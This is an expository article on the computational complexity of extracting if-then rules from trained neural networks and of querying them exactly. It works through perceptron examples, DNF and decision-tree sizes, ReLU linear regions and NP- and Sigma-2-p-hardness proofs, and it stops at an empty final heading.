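# The computational complexity of extracting rules from neural networks and of querying them

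## What does it mean to extract rules from a network, or to query it?

Rule extraction turns the function that a trained neural network computes into if-then rules that a person can read. Querying a network means answering an exact question about that function, such as whether any input with a given property can produce a given output. Both tasks exist because a person can learn very little from reading the network's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gave several reasons for this. A typical network of the time already had hundreds or thousands of weights, the effect of one input feature often depends on the values of the others, and a meaningful concept may correspond to a pattern across many units.

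Researchers began publishing extraction methods in 1988. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found a burst of work in the 1990s, then a decline, then renewed interest in recent years. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *The truth will come to light*, were still asking for a consistent theoretical basis for what had been "a disparate collection of empirical results". Computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs as it gets larger, supplies part of that basis. Its theorems show that some forms of extraction can be done quickly, and that a fast method for certain others would disprove assumptions that most computer scientists hold.

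### Networks as functions on yes/no features

Most of the theory uses a simplified setting in which an input consists of n features, each 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and the output is also 1 or 0. A network is then a function from the 2^n possible inputs to {0,1}. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) adopt this restriction in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* because it keeps the definitions simple and still covers several cases of practical interest.

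A feedforward network has layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the result. In a ReLU network, the hidden units (those between input and output) use the activation function max(0, x). A perceptron has no hidden units. It outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

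A perceptron with four features is small enough to work through by hand. Let the weights be 5, 3, 2 and 1 and the threshold 6, so that the output is 1 exactly when

5·x1 + 3·x2 + 2·x3 + 1·x4 ≥ 6.

To find its rules, look for the smallest sets of features whose weights reach 6. No single weight does. The weight 5 together with any other weight does, which gives three pairs: x1 with x2, x1 with x3, and x1 with x4. Without x1 the remaining weights add up to exactly 6, so all three of those features have to be present. The perceptron therefore computes

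(x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3) OR (x1 AND x4) OR (x2 AND x3 AND x4).

It outputs 1 on 8 of the 16 possible inputs: seven of the eight with x1 = 1, and the one where only x1 is 0.

Each bracket is the "if" part of a conjunctive rule, an if-then statement whose conditions are joined by AND, such as "if x1 and x2, then the output is 1". The whole expression, an OR of ANDs, is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), and each AND in it is a term. Craven calls a rule valid when the network gives the stated output on every input that meets the rule's conditions, and maximally general when dropping any one condition would make it invalid. "If x1 and x4" is valid, since 5 + 1 = 6 and the other two features can only add to the sum. Without x4, the rule fails on the input 1000, where the sum is 5. Negative weights produce conditions with NOT. In Craven's own example, the weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, the sum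 must exceed 9, and one of the three rules is "if x1 and x2 and not x5".

Any network on yes/no features has an exact description of this sort, because we can write a separate rule for each input on which the output is 1. The remaining questions are how long the description is and how much time it takes to find. Craven points out that n features allow 3^n different conjunctions, because each feature can appear plainly, appear with a NOT, or be absent. That makes 81 conjunctions for four features and about 200 trillion for thirty.

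DNF is one of several target forms for extracted rules. Another is the M-of-N rule, which applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, came to this form after noticing that four conjunctive rules for a single unit were equivalent to "if 3 of {B, C, D, not E} then A". The form includes AND (M = N) and OR (M = 1) as special cases. Because x1 counts for more than the other three features, the running perceptron can be written as a single M-of-N rule only if x1 may be listed twice: at least 3 of {x1, x1, x2, x3, x4}.

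A decision tree tests one feature at a time and branches on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. For the running perceptron, a tree can start with x1. If x1 is 1, the tree tests x2, x3 and x4 in turn and outputs 1 as soon as one of them is 1. If x1 is 0, it tests the same three features and outputs 0 as soon as one is 0. The tree has seven tests and eight leaves.

Rules for networks with real-valued inputs need richer conditions. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe propositional rules, which restrict individual variables to intervals, and oblique rules, which use linear inequalities over several variables at once. For yes/no features, this distinction mostly disappears.

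### Producing rules, checking a rule, asking a question

Three different jobs go under the name of rule extraction, and they differ in difficulty.

Rule extraction takes a network and produces a set of rules that describes all or most of the function the network computes. Every extraction algorithm needs at least enough time to write the rules down, so if even the shortest description is enormous, extraction takes enormous time.

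Checking a rule means deciding whether a given network obeys it. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies this as a separate problem, for rules of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), which means that whenever the input x meets condition φ, the network's output N(x) meets condition ψ. A single counterexample refutes the rule. Wurm wants to check rules because many extraction methods rely on randomness and approximation, so the rules they return may be false, and Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify them. Wurm also asks two questions that don't depend on a particular network, namely whether a set of rules is consistent and whether it is exhaustive. A set is consistent if some network could obey all of its rules at once, and exhaustive if the rules permit at most one output for each input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites earlier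 work on these three questions, but its own proofs concern properties such as monotonicity, which means that raising an input never lowers the output.

We can query a network without extracting rules from it. For example, we can ask how many inputs produce a 1, or whether x4 ever affects the output. In the running example it does, since 1000 gives 0 and 1001 gives 1. Asking why one particular input got its output is also a query.

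Even a perfect rule set can be hard to query, depending on the form of the rules. Suppose someone wants to count the inputs with output 1 from the DNF above. Each two-condition term covers four inputs and the three-condition term covers two, which adds up to 14. The right answer is 8, because the terms overlap and the sum counts some inputs more than once. Such overlaps make counting from a DNF hard in general. In the decision tree, every input ends at exactly one leaf, so adding the counts for the leaves with output 1 gives the right answer: 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8. Barceló and colleagues list this kind of counting as a polynomial-time task for decision trees.

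### What the extractor may look at

A person or program extracting rules from a network has white-box access if it can read the weights, and black-box access if it can only choose inputs and see outputs. The formal vocabulary for the black-box case comes from learning theory. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies learners that identify an unknown set by questioning an oracle, an idealised source of correct answers. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular element is in the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a description of the whole set, and the oracle either confirms it or returns a counterexample, an element that the description gets wrong.

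For a network, a membership query is a single run. For example, the learner inputs 1001 and reads the output, 1. An equivalence query for the perceptron in the running example might propose the rule set "output 1 exactly when x1 = 1". The answer would be no, and the learner would receive either 1000 or 0111 as a counterexample, without being able to choose which.

Membership queries take little computation. *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) uses them to treat rule extraction as a learning problem, where earlier work had treated it as a search. Equivalence queries are harder to answer, because a trained network does not come with an oracle that compares it to a proposed rule set on all 2^n inputs, and making that comparison is itself a checking problem. Angluin describes a substitute, which is to draw inputs at random and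 accept the proposed rules if no disagreement turns up. If the rules are wrong on more than a share ε of inputs, then q random draws all miss the errors with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is below 0.7% for ε = 1% and q = 500. The accepted rules are therefore only probably approximately correct, and they can miss a rare exception.

The type of access can greatly affect how hard it is to extract a rule, as an extreme case shows. A perceptron outputs 1 on exactly one input if it has weight 1 on each feature that must be present, weight −1 on each that must be absent, and a threshold equal to the number of positive weights. Anyone who can see the weights can read the rule directly from them. Angluin proved that a learner who cannot see the weights may need 2^n − 1 queries for n features, even with equivalence queries allowed, provided that each equivalence query proposes a function that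 also outputs 1 on exactly one input. With thirty features, that is more than a billion queries.

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, by Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle (1995), sorts extraction methods along five dimensions: the expressive power of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internals, whether it needs a special training procedure, the quality of the rules, and how much computation the method needs. Later surveys have mostly sorted methods only by their use of the network's internals. This older division resembles the one between white-box and black-box access but does not match it.

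Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them. In an example from Craven, the output unit is on if any of three hidden units is on, and the rules for those hidden units are "x1 and x2", "x2 and x3 and x4", and "x5". Substituting these rules into the output unit's rule gives a DNF with three terms. This step assumes that every hidden unit is effectively either on or off, and Craven objected that units in trained networks often take values in between. The rule sets also tend to grow with the size of the network, even when the function it computes is no more complicated.

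Pedagogical methods describe a network's output directly in terms of its input. For example, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that makes membership queries to the network and grows a decision tree from the answers. Eclectic methods combine the pedagogical and decompositional approaches.

The labels are ambiguous for some methods. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define pedagogical methods as ones that do not use the network's internals. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, counts among them the validity interval analysis in Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. Its rules do run directly from inputs to outputs, but it tests a candidate rule by passing ranges of possible activation forward and backward through the layers, which requires the weights. For complexity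 results, we therefore need to establish what a method may read, whatever its label.

### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theorists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. A network's size is roughly the number of digits needed to write down its weights and biases. Trying all 2^n inputs is not efficient, because each additional feature doubles the number of inputs to try. The classes below group problems by how hard they are to solve.

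| Class | What puts a problem in the class | Example about a network |
|---|---|---|
| P | A polynomial-time method solves it | What is the output on this input? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time | Is there an input with output 1? |
| coNP | Every "no" has such a proof | Does this rule hold on every input? |
| Sigma-2-p | An NP method solves it, given free answers to NP questions | Is there a valid rule for output 1 with at most k conditions? |
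| #P | It asks for the number of short proofs of an NP problem | How many inputs have output 1? |

In the NP example, the input itself is the proof, and running the network on it checks that proof. In the coNP example, a counterexample quickly shows that a rule fails, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof, for networks in general, that a rule holds for every input. The Sigma-2-p example requires both finding a short rule and verifying that no input breaks it. For the perceptron in the running example, the answer is yes for k = 2, because the rule "x1 and x2" works, and no for k = 1.

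A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula has no such assignment is coNP-complete, and counting such assignments is #P-complete. Barceló and colleagues report the strong consensus that P, NP and Sigma-2-p are each strictly harder than the one before, with #P believed to be harder still. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, so every hardness result of this kind depends on the assumption that they differ.

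The same question can fall into different complexity classes for different networks. For a perceptron, it is easy to tell whether any input gives output 1, by checking whether the sum reaches the threshold when only the features with positive weights are on. With hidden layers, the question becomes NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues use such differences in complexity, for questions about single decisions, to compare how interpretable different kinds of model are.

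The usual way to prove a problem hard is a reduction, a fast translation of a problem already known to be hard into the new one. Here, the reduction starts with a formula that is an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of three variables or negated variables, for example (x1 OR NOT x2 OR x3). One threshold unit can compute a clause. In this example, x1 and x3 have weight 1, x2 has weight −1, and the threshold is 0. The sum falls below 0 only when x1 and x3 are 0 and x2 is 1, which is the only way to make the clause false. The network has one such hidden unit per clause and an output unit that is on only when all the hidden units are on. It is about as large as the formula, and it outputs 1 on exactly the assignments that make the formula true.

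The rule "the output is 0 for every input" holds for this network exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. A fast method for checking rules on arbitrary networks would therefore also recognise unsatisfiable formulas quickly, and no such method is known. Wurm's proof uses the same approach for networks with ReLU units and real-valued inputs, so its construction must also handle values between 0 and 1.

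Translating formulas into networks shows that checking rules is at least as hard as the formula problem, while translating networks into formulas would only show that it is no harder. The networks in such a proof are built for the purpose rather than produced by training. The proof gives a worst-case result, that no method is fast on every network unless P = NP. It doesn't show how often hard networks occur. In 1996, Mostefa Golea proved another worst-case result, that extracting rules is NP-hard in many cases. Zhou singled it out as the field's salient theoretical discovery.

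### Two reasons to extract rules

What counts as a good rule set depends on what the rules are for. Zhou pointed out that the field had been pursuing two aims at once without noticing that they conflict. One, which Zhou calls "rule extraction using neural networks", is to use a network to produce an accurate model that people can read. The other, "rule extraction for neural networks", is to understand a particular trained network.

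The conflict shows in two measures that researchers had routinely reported side by side. Write f_R for the function that the rules compute, f_N for the network's function, and h for the correct answer. Then

fidelity = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)), and accuracy = 1 − Prob(f_R(x) ≠ h(x)).

Wherever the network makes a mistake, the rules must either copy it and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Suppose the correct answer in the running perceptron example is x1. The perceptron then errs on two of the sixteen inputs, 1000 and 0111. The one-condition rule "output 1 exactly when x1 = 1" has perfect accuracy and a fidelity of 14/16, while the four-term DNF has perfect fidelity and an accuracy of 14/16. The short rule is better for someone who wants a good classifier, but the DNF is better for someone who wants to know what the perceptron does, because the short rule leaves out both of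 the perceptron's mistakes.

Zhou cites half a dozen papers in which the extracted rules generalised better than the network they came from, and notes that raising such rules to 100% fidelity would lower their accuracy to the network's level. Zhou therefore proposes dropping fidelity as a criterion when the aim is an accurate model, and dropping accuracy when the aim is to understand the network. In the second case, rules that outperform the network are even unwelcome, because they cannot show how it works.

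The complexity questions defined above all concern extraction for the network, so they involve f_N and not h. They also use a stricter standard of fidelity than the experimental literature, which usually measures it on a set of test examples. A rule set can agree with the network on every test example and still disagree with it on other inputs, so a proof that a rule holds has to cover every input.

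Even with perfect fidelity, rules of this kind describe only which function a network computes, not how its weights and units compute it. For example, a perceptron with weights 2, 1, 1 and 1 and threshold 3 gives the same output as the running example on all sixteen inputs, so the two have the same DNF, although their weights differ.

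## How many rules does a network need?

Extracting rules takes at least as long as writing them out, and some small networks compute functions whose shortest DNF has hundreds of thousands of terms. This limit comes from counting, so unlike the hardness results based on reductions, it would hold even if P equaled NP.

### Majority and parity

A perceptron with 21 features, every weight equal to 1 and a threshold of 11 outputs 1 when a majority of the features are 1. We can write it as a DNF with one term for each set of 11 features, such as "x1 and x2 and … and x11". This DNF has 352,716 terms, the number of ways to choose 11 features out of 21.

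No correct DNF for majority is shorter. An input with exactly 11 ones has output 1, so some term T in the DNF is true for it. T has to list all 11 of the features that are 1. If it left one out, we could switch that feature to 0 and T would still be true, although only ten features would now be 1 and the output should be 0. Any other input with exactly 11 ones has a 0 in at least one of T's 11 features, so T is false for that input and the DNF needs another term. Each of the 352,716 inputs with exactly 11 ones therefore needs its own term. Writing rules for output 0 instead takes just as many terms, because the output is 0 when at least 11 features are 0, and the same argument applies.

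The parity function on 20 features, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1, is even worse. A network with 20 hidden threshold units can compute it. Every hidden unit adds up all 20 features, and unit k is on when the sum is at least k. The output unit gives the hidden units the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and has threshold 1. If seven features are 1, the first seven hidden units are on and the output unit receives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If eight features are 1, it receives 0. The network's weights and thresholds are 441 small integers in total.

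In a DNF for parity, every term has to include all 20 features. If a term omitted a feature, flipping that feature would change the correct output but leave the term true. Each term is therefore true for exactly one input. Half of the 2^20 inputs have an odd number of ones, so the DNF needs 524,288 terms of 20 conditions each, or more than ten million conditions in total.

A computer could print either of these DNFs in moments, but nobody could read them. For slightly larger networks, even printing the DNF becomes impractical. Each extra feature doubles the number of terms in the DNF for parity, and the DNF for majority grows almost as fast. A single perceptron can still compute majority on 41 features, but the DNF has about 269 billion terms.

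Allowing some errors does not make a small DNF for parity possible. A rule with fewer than 20 conditions is right on exactly half of the inputs it covers. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, credits Johan Håstad with the general theorem, from 1986, that circuits with few layers cannot even approximate parity unless they are exponentially large. The theorem applies to DNFs because a DNF is a circuit with one layer of ANDs and one OR.

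### The same functions in other rule languages

Majority has a huge DNF but can be written as a single M-of-N rule, "at least 11 of the 21 features". Parity can't be written as a single "at least" rule, because switching a given feature from 0 to 1 in such a rule can change the output in only one direction, whereas in parity the direction depends on the other features. But Wurm's definition of M-of-N rules also allows "exactly M of N", so ten rules are enough for parity on the 20 features, one for each odd M from 1 to 19.

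Decision trees for both functions are large. Each leaf with output 1 corresponds to a term of a DNF, so a tree for majority needs at least 352,716 leaves with output 1 and as many with output 0. A tree for parity has to test all 20 features on every path.

A binary decision diagram is a decision tree in which different branches may lead to the same node. For parity, the diagram only has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, so it needs one node for the first feature and two for each of the other 19. For majority, it has to track the numbers of both ones and zeros so far, which takes 121 nodes.

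| Smallest description | Majority of 21 | Parity of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DNF | 352,716 terms | 524,288 terms |
| Decision tree | 705,432 leaves | 1,048,576 leaves |
| Binary decision diagram, features in a fixed order | 121 tests | 39 tests |
| M-of-N rules | 1 rule | 10 rules, using "exactly" |

Finding a small diagram for an arbitrary network is a separate problem, and often a hard one.

These differences matter for claims that a network has no simple logic. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, searched for M-of-N rules that describe individual units inside deep networks. In the internal layers, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate enough, and they suggested that rule extraction as a general-purpose way of explaining a network's internal logic "may be impossible". They measured a rule's complexity by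 the length of its DNF, relative to the longest DNF of any M-of-N rule on the same number of features. On that scale, "at least 11 of the 21 features" gets the worst possible score. The choice of scale affects which rules count as too complex but not how accurate an M-of-N rule can be, so it can't account for the whole finding. Still, their search would fail on a unit that computed parity, even though a 39-node diagram describes such a unit perfectly. The results were much better in the final layer of some networks, where rules using as few as 3 of 128 units often reached over 99% accuracy.

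A small network's list of weights is a short description of what it computes. The claim that the network has no simple logic can therefore only mean that it has no short description in some particular language that people find readable. Some functions have no short description in any language, but small networks do not compute them. There are 2^1,048,576 different functions on 20 yes/no features, so any fixed language needs about a million bits to specify most of them.

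### Linear regions of ReLU networks

When the inputs are real numbers, we can count the pieces of a ReLU network's function instead of its inputs. A ReLU unit is active when its weighted sum is positive. It then outputs that sum unchanged, and otherwise it outputs 0. For any fixed set of active units, the whole network therefore computes a single linear function of the input (plus a constant). The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) defines a linear region as the set of inputs that activate the same units.

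In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit cuts the input space in two along a straight boundary. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven parts, so three units on two inputs produce at most seven regions, although three units could in principle have eight on/off patterns. On a single input, n units produce at most n + 1 regions.

Extra layers can produce far more. Telgarsky's example starts from a block of three ReLU units that computes

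f(z) = max(0, 2·max(0, z) − 4·max(0, z − 1/2)).

f(z) rises in a straight line from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1/2, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at z = 1. If a second copy of the block takes this output as its input, the second copy's output rises and falls once while the first copy's output rises, and again while it falls. This produces a zigzag with two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so twenty copies, with 60 units in total, give 1,048,576 pieces. A single hidden layer of 60 units would give at most 61.

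The same happens with more inputs. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives a general lower bound on the maximum number of regions over all choices of weights, and this bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. For two inputs and five hidden layers of ten units each, the bound is 21,875,000 regions. A network with the same 50 units in one hidden layer can have at most 1,276.

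The zigzag depends on carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, showed that a little random noise in the weights removes most of its pieces. They also trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and counted the regions along straight lines through the input space. The count stayed close to the number of units throughout training. But a line covers very little of a space with 784 dimensions, one per pixel. For the whole space, Hanin and Rolnick's rough estimate was the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, which is modest for two inputs but can be enormous for many.

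Even counting the regions of a given network is hard. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that the exact count is #P-hard for networks with a single hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, just deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard. The paper also identifies six definitions of "linear region" in the literature that do not agree. One small example network has seven regions if every on/off pattern counts separately, but three under some definitions based only on the function computed.

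### Turning a network into a tree

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network has an exactly equivalent decision tree. The usual construction has one level per hidden unit, and each level tests whether that unit is active. For a unit in the first layer, the test is a linear inequality on the inputs. For a unit in a later layer, the path through the tree determines which earlier units are active, so the test is also a linear inequality on the inputs, whose coefficients depend on the path. Each leaf holds the linear function that the network computes for that path's pattern of active units.

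A tree with one level per hidden unit can have 2^n leaves for n units, which is 32 for five units and over a billion for thirty. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) used this to store very large trees compactly, by training small networks to represent them.

A conversion algorithm can leave out branches whose pattern no input produces, and there are usually many of these. Even so, any tree of this kind for the 60-unit zigzag network needs at least 1,048,576 leaves. Each test cuts the input line at one point, so each leaf covers a single interval, and its linear function can match only one of the network's straight pieces. Telgarsky proved that even approximating a zigzag network can require a very large tree, at least when each leaf holds a constant. For example, every such tree with up to 134 million nodes differs by at least 1/64 on average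 from one zigzag network with 93 units and outputs between 0 and 1.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoid the size problem by building only the branches that the training data reach. Extrapolating from experiments on three small datasets, they estimate that their algorithm would convert a network with 10,000 hidden units in 3 to 30 minutes, where an earlier algorithm would take about 6 × 10^49 years. The tree therefore has no branch for an on/off pattern that is absent from the training data, unless someone adds one later. The tree's tests are also weighted sums of many features, and Monke and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand. They summarise the trees with scores for how much each feature matters.

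### Functions that no finite set of rules determines

Wurm proved that if a ReLU network obeys a finite set of propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules, and the rules are exhaustive, meaning that they allow only one output for each input, then the network computes a constant function. Any finite set of such rules that a non-constant ReLU network obeys is therefore also obeyed by some other function, however many rules the set contains.

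The proof constructs the different function. A non-constant network N has a linear region where its output has a non-zero slope, and we can choose a small box inside that region. There are only finitely many rules, so we can shrink the box until each rule's "if" part holds either everywhere in the box or nowhere in it. The proof then builds a second network, N′, which shifts the input and then applies N. The shift moves each point in the box by half its distance to the nearest face, in a direction that changes N's output, and leaves points outside the box fixed. ReLU units can compute this shift because it is continuous and piecewise linear.

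N′ satisfies all the rules that N satisfies. Its output at a point x in the box is N(y), where y is another point in the same box. The same rules apply at x and y, and N(y) satisfies them. But N′ is a different function from N, because when x is the centre of the box, y is a quarter of the box's width away, and N has a different value there.

For example, let N(x) = max(0, x) and let the box be the interval from 0 to 1. Then N(1/2) is 1/2 and N′(1/2) is 3/4, but both functions obey the rule "if x is between 0 and 1, then the output is between 0 and 1". Replacing this rule with a thousand rules, each for a shorter interval, would force N′ closer to N, but the same construction would work inside any one of those intervals.

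The "then" part of these rules can't express the output in terms of the input. It can require the output to lie between 0 and 1, but not to equal x. The exact decision tree doesn't contradict the theorem, because its leaves do contain statements like "the output equals x". Wurm also considers monotonicity rules, which compare the outputs at two inputs. On their own they never determine a function, since every constant function satisfies all of them. Wurm leaves open whether they could when combined with the other kinds.

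The theorem does not apply to networks with yes/no inputs and outputs, because its proof relies on inputs that can be moved slightly and an output that changes gradually. For example, the four-feature perceptron with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 isn't constant, yet two rules determine it completely: the output is 1 if its DNF is true, and 0 if its DNF is false.

The theorem also doesn't apply to networks that sort real-valued inputs into two classes. The inputs in each class form a finite number of flat-sided pieces, which oblique rules can describe exactly. But the number of pieces can be very large. If the 60-unit zigzag network outputs "yes" whenever its value is at least 1/2, the "yes" inputs form 524,288 separate intervals, and a DNF needs a term for each.

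## How hard is it to find the smallest or most accurate rules?

Majority and parity are hard to write as a DNF because every DNF for them is long. Other networks have a very short DNF, but no known method finds it quickly. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996), a workshop paper, addresses this kind of difficulty. Later readers know the paper mostly second-hand. Zhou summarizes it in one sentence, saying that extracting rules, whether from a trained network or directly from data, is NP-hard in many cases. Zhou doesn't list the cases or sketch the proofs, but a basic hardness result of this kind is easy to prove from scratch.

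### A short DNF that is hard to find

The earlier translation turns a formula F into a network that outputs 1 on exactly the assignments that make F true. The network has one hidden unit per clause and outputs 1 only when all of them are on. For example, if the clauses are (x1 OR x2), (x1 OR NOT x2), (NOT x1 OR x2) and (NOT x1 OR NOT x2), each of the four possible inputs makes one clause false, so the network always outputs 0. If we delete the last clause's unit and lower the output unit's threshold from 4 to 3, the network outputs 1 only on the input 11, and its DNF is "x1 and x2".

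The smallest DNF for a network that always outputs 0 has no terms, because an OR of no terms is always false. Any other function needs at least one term. So if a network computes a Boolean formula F, its smallest DNF is empty exactly when F has no satisfying assignment. A fast method for finding smallest DNFs would therefore also give a fast way to recognise unsatisfiable formulas, so finding the smallest DNF is coNP-hard.

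Finding the smallest DNF is hard even when that DNF is short. Suppose an extractor has to be fast only in that case and may take longer otherwise. We could run it on the network for F and stop it after the time it would need to return an empty DNF. If it had not finished by then, F would have to be satisfiable. The extractor would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

The problem is still hard if we accept a DNF that is somewhat longer than necessary. The proof adds 22 features to the network, y1 to y21 and z. It also adds one hidden unit that is on when at least 11 of the y features are 1, and another that copies z. If F has C clauses, the output unit has threshold C + 1 and gives weight C + 1 to the copy of z and weight 1 to every other hidden unit. The network then outputs 1 when z = 1, or when F is true and a majority of the y features are 1.

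If F is unsatisfiable, this network's smallest DNF is the single term "z". If F is satisfiable, we can set z to 0 and the original features to a satisfying assignment, which leaves majority on 21 features, and that needs 352,716 terms. Fixing some features never increases the number of terms in a DNF, so the whole network needs at least that many. An extractor that guaranteed a DNF with fewer than 352,716 times the minimum number of terms would therefore have to decide whether F is satisfiable. We can make this gap as large as we like by adding more y features.

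### Why a perfect satisfiability solver would not be enough

The proof so far shows that the problem is coNP-hard, but it is probably harder than that. The yes/no version is to decide whether a network has an exact DNF with at most k conditions in total. Such a DNF proves that the answer is yes, but checking it means deciding whether it differs from the network on any input, which is an NP question. An NP algorithm with an oracle for NP questions can guess the DNF, ask the oracle that question once, and accept if the answer is no, so the problem is in Sigma-2-p.

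The guessed DNF has to be short enough to write down in polynomial time, but the DNF for a small network can be exponentially long. Complexity theorists handle this by writing k as k tally marks, so that the size of the input grows with the size of the DNF being sought.

Finding the smallest DNF that fits a given list of labelled examples is only in NP, because we can check a candidate by trying it on each example. For a network, we have to compare the candidate with the network on all 2^n inputs, which raises the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

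Umans (1998), in *The Minimum Equivalent DNF Problem and Shortest Implicants*, proved that deciding whether a given DNF has an equivalent DNF with at most k conditions is Sigma-2-p-complete. We can turn any DNF into a network with one hidden unit per term and an output unit that is on when at least one hidden unit is on. For instance, the hidden unit for "x1 and not x2" has weights 1 and −1 and threshold 1. Umans's problem is therefore a special case of deciding whether a given network has an equivalent DNF with at most k conditions, so the network problem is also Sigma-2-p-complete, even for networks with a single hidden layer.

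In the networks that this translation produces, anyone can read a correct DNF directly from the weights, so the only difficulty is shortening it. For methods that first extract a long rule set and then simplify it, simplification can therefore be the harder step. The difficulty of shortening also limits what better satisfiability solvers could do. A perfect solver would check any candidate DNF in one step, but nobody knows how to find the smallest DNF with only polynomially many calls.

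### Rule sets with and without NOT

A small rule set would be easier to trust as an account of the network if it were the only one of its size. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler asked in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* when extraction gives a unique result without redundancy, and were surprised to find no answer in the literature.

Lehmann and colleagues state rules as propositional logic programs, which are sets of clauses such as "q ← p, not r". This clause means that output q is on if input p is on and input r is off. For a network with a single output, a program is a DNF with one clause per term. They call a program definite if it never uses NOT, and reduced if no clause repeats a condition, contradicts itself, or contains all the conditions of another clause for the same output.

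Definite programs can describe only monotone functions, in which switching an input on never switches an output off. Lehmann and colleagues proved that each such function has exactly one reduced definite program, which is also the smallest. To see why, suppose that two reduced programs compute the same function and that the first has a clause with the set of conditions A. When only the inputs in A are on, the output is on, so the second program must have a clause whose conditions B all lie within A. When only the inputs in B are on, the output is on again, so the first program must have a clause whose conditions all lie within B, and so within A. Because the first program is reduced, that clause can only be A itself, so A and B are the same. Every clause of one program therefore appears in the other.

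Their algorithm for finding this program needs only membership queries. It tries the inputs in order, starting with those that have the fewest features on. Whenever an input turns the output on and no existing clause covers it, the algorithm adds a clause listing the features that are on. The perceptron with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1 and threshold 6 is monotone because none of its weights is negative. The algorithm adds no clauses for inputs with fewer than two features on. Among the pairs, it adds clauses for x1 with x2, x1 with x3, and x1 with x4. Among the triples, it adds only the clause for x2 with x3 and x4, and the input 1111 requires no new clause. The result is the four-term DNF, which is therefore the only reduced definite description of this perceptron.

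The algorithm tries all 2^n inputs, so its running time is exponential. If someone knows in advance that no clause has more than three conditions, it can stop after the triples. With thirty features, that means 4,526 inputs instead of more than a billion.

The hardness proof based on unsatisfiable formulas also doesn't apply to monotone networks, because a single run with every feature on shows whether such a network always outputs 0. But a monotone function can still have a very large DNF, as the majority function does.

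When rules may use NOT, the smallest DNF is not always unique. Lehmann and colleagues give an example with three features, in which the output is 1 on 000, 010, 011, 101 and 111. If we leave out rules that are longer than necessary, the only valid rule that covers 000 is "not x1 and not x3", and the only one that covers 101 is "x1 and x3", so a smallest DNF needs both. Together they cover every input with output 1 except 011. Adding either "not x1 and x2" or "x2 and x3" covers that input and gives a DNF of the smallest possible size.

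The two DNFs agree on every input, but they suggest different reasons for the output on 011. In one, the output is on because x1 is off and x2 is on; in the other, it is on because x2 and x3 are both on. Both DNFs are equally faithful to the network, so finding a smallest DNF does not mean finding *the* rules the network follows.

When rules can use NOT, removing obvious redundancy also no longer guarantees the smallest program. For example, the clauses "p ← q" and "p ← not q" form a reduced program by the definition above, but the single clause "p ←", which has no conditions, can replace both. Lehmann and colleagues added a simplification step that handles this case, but they found other programs that it leaves longer than necessary.

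Lehmann and colleagues therefore turned to a greedy algorithm. It first lists every maximally general valid rule, then repeatedly picks the rule that explains the most inputs not yet explained, preferring shorter rules in a tie. On one function of four features, one run returned six rules with 17 conditions in total, while another run that broke the remaining ties differently returned five rules with 14 conditions. For random functions, the average number of rules on the initial list roughly doubled with each additional feature, and was 584 at ten features, out of 59,049 possible conjunctions. They expect real tasks to have fewer, because functions with regular patterns tend to have shorter rules.

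### The best single rule for a network

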